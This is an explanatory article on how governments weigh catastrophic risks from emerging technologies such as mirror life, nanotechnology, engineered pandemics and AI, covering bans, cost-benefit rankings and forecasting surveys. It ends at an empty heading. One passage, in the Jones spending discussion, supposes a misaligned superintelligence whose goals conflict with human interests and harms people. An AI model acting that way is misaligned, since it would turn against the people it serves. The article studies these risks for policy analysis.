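# Catastrophic Risks from New Technologies: How to Rank Them, and Whether to Plan Ahead or Give the Technology Up

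## Dismissing, giving up or preparing for a dangerous technology

Governments sometimes have to decide what to do about a technology that nobody has built yet, but that experts say could be built within a few decades and might kill millions of people. They have no past accidents or track record to guide them. A current example is mirror life, hypothetical organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known living things. Glickstein and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that it could arrive in ten to thirty years. In December 2024, 38 scientists called for a halt to the creation of mirror bacteria, fearing that a leak could spread deadly infection among people, animals and plants, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. Some researchers have nonetheless begun early work in that direction, according to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology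 and mirror life* (2026).

A government can respond to such a warning in three broad ways. Dismissal means treating the risk as too unlikely, distant or speculative to need special action. Relinquishment means choosing not to develop the technology, or not to pursue the knowledge behind it, because it is too dangerous. Advance planning means working to make the technology safer before it arrives, through safe designs, defences, monitoring, rules and agreements.

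The first atomic test, in 1945, is an example of dismissal. A calculation by the physicist Edward Teller had suggested that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Joy (2000) recounts in *Why the future doesn't need us* that a revised calculation cut the chance of destroying the world to three in a million, Teller later ruled it out altogether, and the test went ahead. This dismissal was based on a calculation and covered only one danger. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the project, still arranged for a possible evacuation of part of New Mexico. Many dismissals have a much weaker basis, and for a technology that does not exist there may be no calculation to revise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) notes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that a risk is not negligible just because its probability is hard to quantify.

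The United States practiced relinquishment when it abandoned biological weapons, unilaterally and without preconditions. According to Joy, it reasoned that the weapons would take enormous effort to develop but others could then copy them easily, so the country would be safer if it never developed them.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is an example of advance planning. Firms that make DNA to order compare each request with sequences from dangerous pathogens and check who is asking. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces how the practice began voluntarily in the United States and has since drawn executive and legislative action. DNA synthesis itself is not new, but screening prepares for a time when many more people can turn ordered fragments into a working pathogen.

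### Why the responses do not form a scale

A policy can be strict about one part of a dangerous technology and relaxed about another, so it cannot always be placed on a single scale of strictness that runs from dismissal through planning to relinquishment. Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, rejected such a scale, which an earlier study of nanotechnology regulation had used. They were writing about machines that would build products atom by atom, and they separated control of the machines from control of the products. A machine that could make anything, including weapons and copies of itself, would need very tight control, but a car it made could face much the same safety rules as any other car.

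Preparing for a dangerous technology can also include halting or delaying parts of it. The engineer Eric Drexler, who argued for preparing for nanotechnology, thought that attempts to stop the research outright would fail. But Drexler (1986), in *Engines of Creation*, still wanted "selective, intelligently targeted delay" to hold back particular threats until defences were ready. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later argued for relinquishment "at the right level", in a passage that appears in the Foresight Institute's *Fine-grained relinquishment of nanotechnology*. Fine-grained relinquishment means giving up only the most dangerous designs or uses within a field while the rest of the field goes on. Kurzweil's example was a guideline under which nanotechnologists agree not to build machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment.

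A ban also needs planning. Someone has to decide what it covers, persuade other countries to join and work out what to do if it fails. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, advise American policymakers to start early on whatever takes longest, such as legislation and treaties. They also include a limited role for countermeasures in case prevention fails. A discussion at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) produced a sequence in which scientists and funders would first promise not to create mirror bacteria, preparing the way for stronger government action. Regulating the technologies that would make such bacteria possible would require more debate about which ones to control, and how.

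A fourth attitude, resignation, is easily confused with dismissal. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, who founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in 2002, told Cascio (2006) in the interview *Revolution in a Box* that their position lay between relinquishment and "resignation", by which they meant giving up on managing the technology. A resigned government and a dismissive one may both do nothing, but the resigned one believes the warning. To change its mind, it would need evidence that control can work, whereas the dismissive one would need evidence of danger.

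In the same interview, Phoenix and Treder distinguished two forms of the precautionary principle. The strict form forbids any action that might pose a risk. The active form requires people to choose the less risky course where one exists and to take responsibility for the risks that remain. They preferred the active form because the strict one leaves out the risks of doing nothing. Either form can lead to a halt, but under the active form, supporters of a halt must first compare it with the alternatives.

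### Kinds of halt

Unlike a permanent ban, a moratorium is meant to end at a set time or when stated conditions are met. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that participants at a 2025 biotechnology conference signed an entreaty that nobody should create mirror life until there is convincing evidence that the dangers are not severe. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a worldwide moratorium as a precaution. The entreaty puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, but leaves open who would judge the evidence. If convincing evidence never comes, the halt it asks for would in effect be permanent.

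Halts also differ in what they stop. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids weapons but leaves scientists free to study the same microbes for medicine. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that the scientists who gave the 2024 warning recommended against any research aimed at creating mirror bacteria unless evidence of safety emerges. Joy proposed going further and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Broader halts give up more benefits, because knowledge has more uses than any one product made with it, and they are harder to enforce.

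People who argue about giving up a technology do not always distinguish between halting research and halting commercial production. In 2003 the campaigning organisation ETC Group called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Shutdown of nanotech irresponsible and dangerous, says CRN* (2003) replied that halting all research and development would drive the work underground and could create a dangerous black market. That may well be a good objection to a halt on research, but it has less force against a halt on commercial production.

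### What counts as a catastrophe

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed an estimated 3 to 6 per cent of the world's population. It was a global catastrophe but not an existential one, because humanity recovered.

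The US Congress defined global catastrophic risk and existential risk in law in 2022. Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*) defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It defines existential risk only as the potential for human extinction.

Philosophers have found extinction alone a poor definition of existential catastrophe. One problem is that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the catastrophe is early extinction. Bostrom also counts outcomes that people survive. In one class, humanity never reaches the technological capability it could have had. In others, it reaches that level in a badly and irreversibly flawed form, or reaches it in good shape and then ruins its prospects.

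Relinquishment could itself be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's wider definition, which includes permanent stagnation. One of his stagnation scenarios is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. A ban on a single kind of organism falls far short of that, but a worldwide authority strong enough to suppress whole fields of research forever could qualify, though not under the American statute.

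### Accident, misuse and conflict

The same statute lists "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies among its examples. When choosing a response, it helps to divide the intentional threats into misuse by individuals or small groups and conflict between states. Even if one of a technology's dangers can be dismissed, the others may remain. For example, the physicists of 1945 were right that their test would not ignite the atmosphere, but a nuclear arms race still followed.

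Accidents come from people who mean no harm, and these people are the most likely to respect a halt. Even voluntary relinquishment can therefore do a good deal to prevent accidents. For example, a laboratory that never makes a mirror bacterium cannot leak one. Planning also works well against accidents. Drexler proposed that self-copying machines carry counters to limit the number of copies, or depend on a substance found only in the laboratory.

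A designer trying to prevent misuse faces an intelligent opponent. Drexler expected it to be easy to make self-copying machines harmless, but called keeping them from theft and abuse "a different and greater problem". A voluntary halt does not bind someone who wants to do harm, but it can still help if it comes early enough to keep the necessary tools and methods from being developed. Contributors to Think Global Health make this argument about mirror bacteria, finding it hard to imagine how anyone could stop a sufficiently motivated person once building them became feasible. DNA screening is meant to prevent misuse, but it would do little about a state that makes its own DNA.

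Of the three, conflict between states is the hardest to address by having one country alone give up the technology. Drexler compared giving up nanotechnology and AI unilaterally to disarming in front of an aggressor that no resistance could stop. Preparation is also risky, because a rival may mistake it for a planned attack. Drexler, writing during the Cold War, expected Soviet leaders to see a major Western breakthrough as a great threat and perhaps to strike while they still could. Phoenix and Treder told Cascio that military power was their biggest concern, since it could lead to arms races and pre-emptive strikes.

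Some cases do not fit this division neatly. A government can use a technology against its own citizens, which is neither a war nor the act of a small group, and a secret weapons programme can have an accident.

### Verification and dual-use

When several parties agree to give up a technology, each wants to verify that the others are keeping the agreement. Verification is hardest for dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and harmful uses, because finding the equipment does not prove a violation. According to Joy, the difficulty of verification is directly proportional to the difficulty of telling forbidden work from legitimate work.

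By this standard, nuclear weapons are a relatively easy case. They need particular isotopes of rare metals. Reactors and weapons systems are fairly large, and instruments can detect the radioactivity from a test. Drexler pointed out that dangerous self-copying machines, by contrast, would be microscopic, and that AI software cannot be seen at all. Ordinary biochemistry also leads to nanotechnology in small steps, each useful, so negotiators would find no natural place to draw the line.

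Drexler and Joy largely agree about these obstacles but draw opposite conclusions. Drexler judged a worldwide ban almost impossible to negotiate and enforce. He argued that adequate inspection would place each side's experts permanently in the other's laboratories, which would require them to work as closely as in full cooperation. Joy thought verification was difficult but achievable, though it would reduce privacy and commercial secrecy, and he was encouraged by work under the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention is weak support for his view, given that it entered into force without any inspection system.

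One way around the problem is to watch the steps that lead to a technology. For mirror life, WHO names mirror genomes and mirror proteomes (complete sets of an organism's proteins) as possible precursors. But researchers also want mirror-image molecules for medicine, so the dual-use problem applies to these earlier steps too.

### Where the dispute took shape

The debate over whether to plan for a dangerous technology or relinquish it took its modern form in arguments about nanotechnology. Drexler's 1986 book argued that bans would fail and that the democracies should develop the technology carefully and use it to build defences. In 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, replied in a magazine essay that such defences would be as dangerous as the threat, and called for relinquishment. *Patchwork regulation of nanotech could be grave danger, warns CRN* (2003),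 a statement from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, took a third position, that complete relinquishment and unrestricted development were both dangerous and that safer courses lay between them.

All three were arguing about machines that did not exist. With atomic bombs, biological weapons and recombinant DNA (genetic material that scientists have joined from different sources), there is a record of what people did, and the same questions are worth asking of each case, old or new. How large did people think the risk was at the time? Their estimate matters more here than what anyone learned later, because they had to act on it. Who could build the technology, and could outsiders have detected them doing it? What did governments and scientists do, as opposed to what they announced or signed? And what followed? The last question needs the most care, because if no catastrophe came, a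 good response may have prevented it or it may never have been likely.

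## How catastrophic risks are ranked against other concerns

A government that believes a warning about a new technology still has to decide how much to spend on reducing the risk, when the same money could go to hospitals or flood defences. Analysts may count only the expected deaths among people now alive, or also include people who might live in the future. Charitable funders often look for large problems that attract little money, and many governments plot dangers on a chart of likelihood against impact. These methods can rank the same dangers differently and favour different responses to the same danger.

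### Expected loss among people now alive

Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose a programme would cut the risk of losing all 340 million people in a country by 1 in 10,000. On average, it would save 34,000 lives. If each life is valued at $10 million, the benefit is $340 billion, and the programme is worth funding if it costs less than that.

The $10 million is what economists call the value of a statistical life. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists estimate these amounts from surveys or from behaviour, such as the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. Because the figure is a price for small changes in risk, it cannot be used to price the loss of a whole country. At $10 million each, the lives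 of 340 million Americans would come to $3.4 quadrillion, more than a century of US national income.

The answer moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Expected lives saved | Value at $10 million a life |
|---|---|---|
| The programme cuts the risk by 1 in 10,000 | 34,000 | $340 billion |
| The risk, and so the cut, is ten times smaller | 3,400 | $34 billion |
| The original cut, but only a 20 per cent chance that the programme works | 6,800 | $68 billion |
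| The same, plus a 5 per cent chance that it raises the risk by as much | 5,100 | $51 billion |
| The smaller cut and a 20 per cent chance of working | 680 | $6.8 billion |

A $50 billion programme would pass easily on the first line, fail on the second and barely pass on the fourth. The chance of making things worse should have its own line because work on defences can leak, alarm a rival or spread knowledge of how to do harm.

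The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner applied this kind of reasoning to rare disasters in *Catastrophe* (2004). He also ran the calculation backwards, dividing what a government will pay to remove a danger by the loss the danger would cause, to find the probability that the government's budget implies. He called this inverse cost-benefit analysis. A government that refused to pay $340 million a year to remove an annual risk to all 340 million of its people would be acting as if that risk were below one in ten million. Officials who think the risk is higher cannot defend the refusal by calling the event unlikely.

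Shulman and Thornley make a fuller calculation in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider the risks from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Using published estimates, they put the combined chance of such a catastrophe at 17 per cent or more over a century, or about 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is constant. That gives the average American about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

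They then consider a package of measures, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting over ten years at 7 per cent, the highest rate in standard American practice, reduces this to $646 billion, which is still more than the package's expected cost.

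The weakest number is the 0.1-point cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley support it with a thought experiment. They think that out of every 1,000 worlds that fit the present evidence, the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. That is about a twentieth of the risk they estimate, which seems modest. But if the true risk were ten times lower, the same cut would have to remove more than half of it. If the measures instead removed a twentieth of the lower risk, the benefit would fall to about $65 billion and the package would fail the cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley regard a cut of half a point as more realistic. At $11.8 million a life and a 3 per cent discount rate, that cut is worth about $8 trillion, enough to pass the test even when divided by ten. Most of the difference between the two results comes from how well they assume the measures work.

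Their case for pandemic prevention is firmer because it can rest on a past event, COVID-19, and doesn't require anyone to estimate the odds of something unprecedented. COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, by one estimate. Lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures in the package would cost.

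Even reliable figures for each danger would not be enough to set the whole budget. Martin (2015), in work with the economist Robert Pindyck, showed that a society facing several catastrophes should not necessarily prevent all of them, even if each programme is worth its cost on its own. Large programmes make people poorer, and poorer people have more urgent uses for their remaining money. Five programmes that each cost a tenth of national income might each be worth funding on its own, but together they would take half of that income.

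### Counting future generations

Bostrom argues in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that extinction would be far worse than the death of almost everyone, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants. If Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, 10<sup>16</sup> (ten million billion) people could each live for about a century. By that estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would save 100 million lives on average. His estimates that include space settlement and minds running on computers are many orders of magnitude larger.

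He draws from this a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of concern for humanity as a whole, and accepts that other moral aims exist. It differs from the better-known maximin rule, which is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. Maximin gives little guidance here, since every policy leaves some chance of extinction.

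A common objection is that such vast numbers of lives can justify almost any demand. Someone who attaches a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10<sup>16</sup> lives to a useless project can make it look better than saving 9,000 people for certain. Philosophers call the willingness to accept such bargains fanaticism. Defenders of Bostrom's argument reply that the probabilities are not tiny, since estimates of existential risk this century run to several per cent. That answers the objection for humanity's efforts as a whole, but not for a single project, which may well have little effect on the risk.

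Ignoring probabilities below some threshold would stop the bargains, but an analyst could then dismiss a serious danger by dividing it into many scenarios that each fall below the threshold. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that any theory must accept extreme gambles, sometimes refuse enormous gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or rank options inconsistently.

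The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the calculation on different grounds. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he accepts that the future matters but asks how much of it humanity can expect to get. Suppose every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, the future is worth four centuries' value, and removing this century's risk entirely raises that to five. If the risk is 1 per cent, removing it for this century raises the total from 99 to 100. The gain is one century's value in both cases, because humanity would still face the same risk in every later century.

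Bostrom's billion years contain ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the average risk would have to stay below about two in a million per century. So changing the chance of reaching that future by even a millionth of a percentage point would require keeping the risk far below the usual estimates.

The main reply is that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall sharply and stay low. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in each later one, removing this century's risk gains about 200 centuries' worth of value, which would restore much of the argument. Thorstad doubts that there is good evidence for so large and lasting a fall, and the people who expect one have to explain what would cause it. His criticism does not weaken a case that counts only the deaths of people now alive.

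Shulman and Thornley argue that a government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly important would have reason to impose extreme burdens on its citizens for very small reductions in risk. It might pay researchers large salaries to work on something else, or build isolated colonies whose residents trained to restart civilisation. Voters would not keep such a government in office. Shulman and Thornley conclude that longtermists, people especially concerned with humanity's long-term future, should ask governments only for what ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports, plus any further spending that citizens are willing to fund for the sake of their descendants.

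### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, often begin with the problem instead of a specific programme. They ask how large it is (scale), how little money and effort already go to it (neglectedness), and how much difference more work would make (tractability). The careers organisation 80,000 Hours defines the three so that they multiply together:

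good done per extra dollar = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources per extra dollar)

Suppose two problems each threaten a million expected lives, and doubling the resources for either would solve 1 per cent of it. One receives $100 million a year and the other $3 billion. These budgets are close to Shulman and Thornley's figures for AI catastrophe, on which they thought spending was below $100 million, and for American biosecurity in 2019. An extra $10 million would raise the smaller budget by 10 per cent, saving about 1,000 lives, and the larger by a third of 1 per cent, saving about 33.

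The thirtyfold advantage depends on the assumption that returns shrink steadily as spending grows. This is reasonable when early money goes to the cheapest and best projects, but not when nothing works without a large initial investment, as with a worldwide monitoring network. A problem may also receive little money because nobody knows what to do about it. This is a particular danger with technologies that do not yet exist, because their eventual design may make early defences useless.

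Budgets also miss the main drawback of giving a technology up. A pledge by scientists not to create mirror bacteria costs almost nothing to announce, but it may prevent research and medicines, and a count of dollars already spent on the problem leaves out that loss. The method is better at finding problems that deserve a closer look than at choosing between a halt and a defence.

### Government risk registers

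Many governments rank dangers with a risk register. In the British *National Risk Register* (2023), officials describe a reasonable worst-case scenario for each danger, estimate how likely it is, score its impact from one to five, and place it on a grid. They estimate the likelihood of malicious attacks over the next two years and of other emergencies over the next five. A technology that may be ten to thirty years away, such as mirror life, therefore falls outside the main grid, although the government assesses some slower-developing dangers separately.

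The grid also hides differences between extreme events. The top band for deaths begins just above 1,000, so a disaster that killed 1,500 people could get the same score for deaths as the register's pandemic scenario, which involves up to 840,000. The lowest band for likelihood covers everything below 0.2 per cent, so a chance of 1 in 600 gets the same score as a chance of one in a million. These bands suit emergency planners, who need to know which ordinary services will come under strain, but they work poorly for comparing catastrophes, because much of the expected loss may come from the extreme events that the grid groups together.

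Registers also treat dangers largely one at a time. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats* describes research on slower and more entangled collapses, in which one shock weakens the systems that would have absorbed the next. An official who compiles a register also has to satisfy both politicians and scientists. The paper cites Claire Craig, who has studied how the British government communicates risk, as observing that politicians fear having failed to act, while scientists fear reporting a finding that turns out to be weak.

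The American law that defines global catastrophic risk requires a longer-term assessment, covering the next thirty years and including expert estimates of the likelihood and consequences of such risks. But no risk register can rank spending by itself, because a risk's position on a grid of likelihood and consequences does not show how much it would cost to reduce.

### Where the probabilities come from

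No event in recorded history has killed 5 billion people, so nobody can calculate the chance of one from past frequency. Many analyses start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* (2020) that the total existential risk over the next century is one in six. He put the risk from AI at 10 per cent by multiplying a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if it arrives. He put engineered pandemics at 3 per cent and nuclear war at 0.1 per cent. These figures are one informed person's judgement and do not come from a statistical model.

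The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was an attempt to improve forecasts by having people with different views argue. It ran from June to October 2022, and its 169 participants included experts on the dangers in question and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Participants worked through four stages and earned rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

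The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert saw a 20 per cent chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster put them at 9 and 1 per cent. The groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. The journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts.

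Because the experts' estimate of extinction risk is six times the superforecasters', using the superforecasters' figure would cut the $340 billion benefit in the earlier example to about $57 billion, assuming the programme removes a fixed share of the risk. The ranking of the dangers can also depend on whose estimates are used. Superforecasters rated extinction from nuclear war about seven times as likely as extinction from engineered pathogens, according to figures that readers took from the full report and discussed under the institute's announcement. Ord estimated that engineered pandemics were thirty times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe.

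Neither group is clearly right. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found the two groups about equally accurate. Both had underestimated progress in AI, though participants were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, to an AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year. Across participants, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk, so the experts' better forecast on this question is weak evidence for their greater worry about AI.

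Both sets of numbers are open to doubt. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and about half the experts dropped out. The wording of a question can matter even more. In a separate survey, members of the public who answered in odds gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An institute employee thought the effect would be smaller among people used to working with probabilities, but readers pointed out that even a much smaller effect could change the estimates greatly.

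A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), gives separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. Experts estimated the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. With slow progress, the median estimate was 0.08 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2100. With rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, it was 1 per cent by 2030 and 10 per cent by 2100. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk to AI in the rapid case and roughly 30 per cent in the slow case. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from a month earlier, which found that over nine months both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact.

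The 10 per cent in that survey and Ord's 10 per cent for AI refer to different events, so the survey does not confirm his estimate. Ord was estimating existential risk, and humanity could probably recover from the loss of a tenth of its people.

### Jones on how much to spend on AI risk

The economist Charles Jones turns such probabilities into a budget. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, imagines a person who divides income between ordinary consumption and reducing the danger from AI. The danger comes once, after about ten years. Spending on safety improves the odds of living through it but leaves less to enjoy now. At the best balance,

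s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

where s is the share of income that goes to safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life is the value of a person's remaining years divided by one year's consumption, or about 180 for an average American. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent, the right side comes to 1.8 per cent, so even these cautious figures justify spending nearly 2 per cent of national income a year.

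In the full model, some of the risk cannot be removed at any price, and each further dollar does less. In Jones's central case, the risk is 1 per cent and half of it is removable. Spending a whole year's national income would eliminate half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of national income every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of national income and was at least 1 per cent in about 65 per cent of the runs. These calculations give no weight to future generations.

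In a third of the simulations, however, the best amount to spend on safety was zero. In the model, this happens when the risk is ten times lower than in the central case or when spending is five times less effective, because the first dollar then buys too little safety to be worth giving up a dollar of consumption. This result may be too pessimistic about safety spending, since the first projects could in practice be unusually cheap and useful. Still, people who agree on the value of life can reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about whether safety research works. Jones had no measurements of its effectiveness and assumed a range.

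Jones compares the result with COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of national income in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. The comparison makes the large percentages seem less strange, but he does not argue that the response to COVID-19 was the right size. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) identifies another assumption, that a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with human interests) would harm people. An economist who doubted that would have to use a lower estimate of the risk in the formula.

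### Hidden values and democratic choice

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that much research on existential risk builds a particular moral outlook into its definitions. Defining catastrophe as the loss of humanity's "potential" requires someone to decide what that potential is. Bostrom's definition includes permanent stagnation, so it could cover a society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years with little technical progress. Few people would class that future with extinction. Cremer and Kemp argue that a small, unrepresentative group should not settle such questions for everyone.

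They also criticise the way researchers rank the dangers. Looking for a single event that could kill everyone tends to favour speculative threats, because scenarios involving machines that nobody has built are hard to rule out. Climate change has far more evidence behind it but may rank lower because no single mechanism would kill everyone, even if it makes war and famine more likely. They would ask how much each process adds to the overall chance of extinction, given how societies respond.

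Responses to catastrophic risks can also be dangerous. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that some future technology might make mass destruction so easy that only extreme surveillance and policing could prevent it. Cremer and Kemp warn that an authoritarian state could take over such a system. They also note that Ord ranks AI as the greatest danger but recommends research into safer advanced AI over a moratorium. Ranking a risk highly therefore does not settle whether to plan ahead for a technology or give it up.

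Shulman and Thornley's approach avoids part of this criticism because it bases its prices on what ordinary citizens will pay for their own safety, and does not depend on the view that creating more happy people is good. It still contains moral choices. Their main calculation gives no value to foreign lives, and prices based on willingness to pay tend to rise with income. But these choices are visible, so a legislature can change them more easily than if they were part of the definition of a catastrophe.

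Cremer and Kemp want public deliberation to help decide which risks are worth taking. They also want researchers to study how a catastrophe might happen separately from how bad it would be. But public deliberation cannot replace technical estimates, because citizens can decide how much they would give up to avoid a 1 per cent risk but cannot tell whether the risk is 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

### What holds without the far future

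The case for spending much more on preventing pandemics holds even if distant generations are given no weight and no catastrophe worse than COVID-19 is possible. The case for Shulman and Thornley's whole package also holds without giving weight to distant generations, provided that the risk and the effect of the measures are close to their estimates. For AI, large spending is justified on Jones's central assumptions, but not if the danger is ten times smaller than he assumes.

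Other priorities depend on how much weight future generations are given. A refuge in which a few thousand people could outlast a disaster would save hardly anyone now alive, so it matters mainly for the generations that might follow. Shulman and Thornley would let citizens pay for one if they chose, and $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion. Nuclear war is a much higher priority for someone concerned with deaths today than for someone concerned with humanity's long-term future. Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5 per cent, but the chance that one would permanently destroy humanity's prospects at only 0.1 per cent.

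Shulman and Thornley argue that the practical difference would still be small, because the best projects for saving people now are often also the best for preventing extinction, and because each further project has less risk left to remove. They illustrate the second point with a danger that needs two failures in a row, each with a 10 per cent chance. Halving one chance cuts the total risk from 1 to 0.5 per cent, but then halving the other cuts it by only another 0.25 percentage points. The argument is plausible for spending on defences.

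The case for a long halt depends partly on whether one counts future lives or only people now alive. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that, for someone who wants the largest number of good future lives, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by more than ten million years. On that view, a pause of a few decades does almost no harm if it makes a technology safer, while a permanent ban may itself be a catastrophe. For people now alive, decades without a new medical technology could mean dying of a disease it would have cured. In earlier work on whether to develop AI at all, Jones found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. A person who cares only about the present generation may thus support heavy spending on safety and still oppose a long moratorium.

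## Why catastrophic technological risks may get too little attention

People who call catastrophic risks neglected mean that these risks get much less attention and money than is warranted under the ranking methods, given reasonable estimates of the danger and of what prevention can achieve. A risk that receives billions of dollars can still be neglected by this standard, and very little spending may be enough for another.

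### What the spending figures show

Shulman and Thornley's package would cost up to $40 billion a year, far more than the $3 billion or so that the United States spent on biosecurity in 2019 and the $100 million or less that they thought was being spent on preventing AI catastrophe. Jones's figures imply a wider gap for AI. In about two-thirds of his simulations, it was worth spending at least 1 per cent of national income, or roughly $300 billion a year for the United States. Current spending is uncertain because companies now do much of the work on AI safety and seldom publish what they spend. But even if spending had grown a hundredfold since Shulman and Thornley's estimate, it would be only a thirtieth of that $300 billion. There is no gap in the third of Jones's simulations where the best amount to spend was zero.

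The Biological Weapons Convention is a common example of neglect. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put its annual budget at $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. Its small support unit also seeks outside money, for instance to help African countries apply the treaty, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The Government of Canada's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026) describes one grant of C$4.5 million over three years for work on the treaty in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Pacific. Converted to US dollars, the grant's yearly average is not far below Ord's figure for the whole convention.

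The equivalent body for chemical weapons has a 2026 budget of €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification, and plans 210 industry inspections (OPCW, 2025). Much of the difference arises because only the chemical treaty provides for inspections. A small budget is also poor evidence that a treaty has failed. CBW Events (2026), a service that reports on the biological convention's meetings, notes that biological weapons have not spread in the way many commentators feared. Still, infections, unlike chemicals, can spread from person to person, so a funder who went by expected loss would need a good reason to give the biological treaty so much less. One possible reason is that inspectors would find it hard to tell a weapons laboratory from a medical one.

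### Who pays for safety and who gains

In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a May 2026 lecture published by the Australian Treasury, Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, looks for the causes of low spending on preventing global catastrophes. Safety from a global catastrophe is a public good, meaning it protects everyone, including those who paid nothing for it. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and prevents $20 billion of expected losses, which would fall evenly on the world's population. A country with 4 per cent of that population would gain $800 million, less than the programme costs, so it would do better to wait for others to pay, and if every country waits, the programme never happens.

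This explains the behaviour of small countries better than that of the United States. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's people, but Shulman and Thornley found their package worth its cost counting only American lives. If they are right, the American government is turning down a package that would benefit Americans by more than it cost, even if no other country contributed.

Companies have a similar reason to underinvest in safety. Leigh argues that markets reward dangerous capability more reliably than defensive capacity. A firm can sell a more powerful AI model, but much of the benefit of its safety research goes to rivals and people who are not its customers. The argument is weaker where customers will pay for protection themselves, as they do for reliable software.

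People who have not been born cannot vote, buy insurance or sue. Leigh counts this as a further cause of underspending, provided one gives weight to lives that might never begin. It could explain why governments do not build refuges, which would mostly benefit later generations, but not why they fail to buy protection that would be worth the price to voters alive today.

### Dangers that nobody remembers

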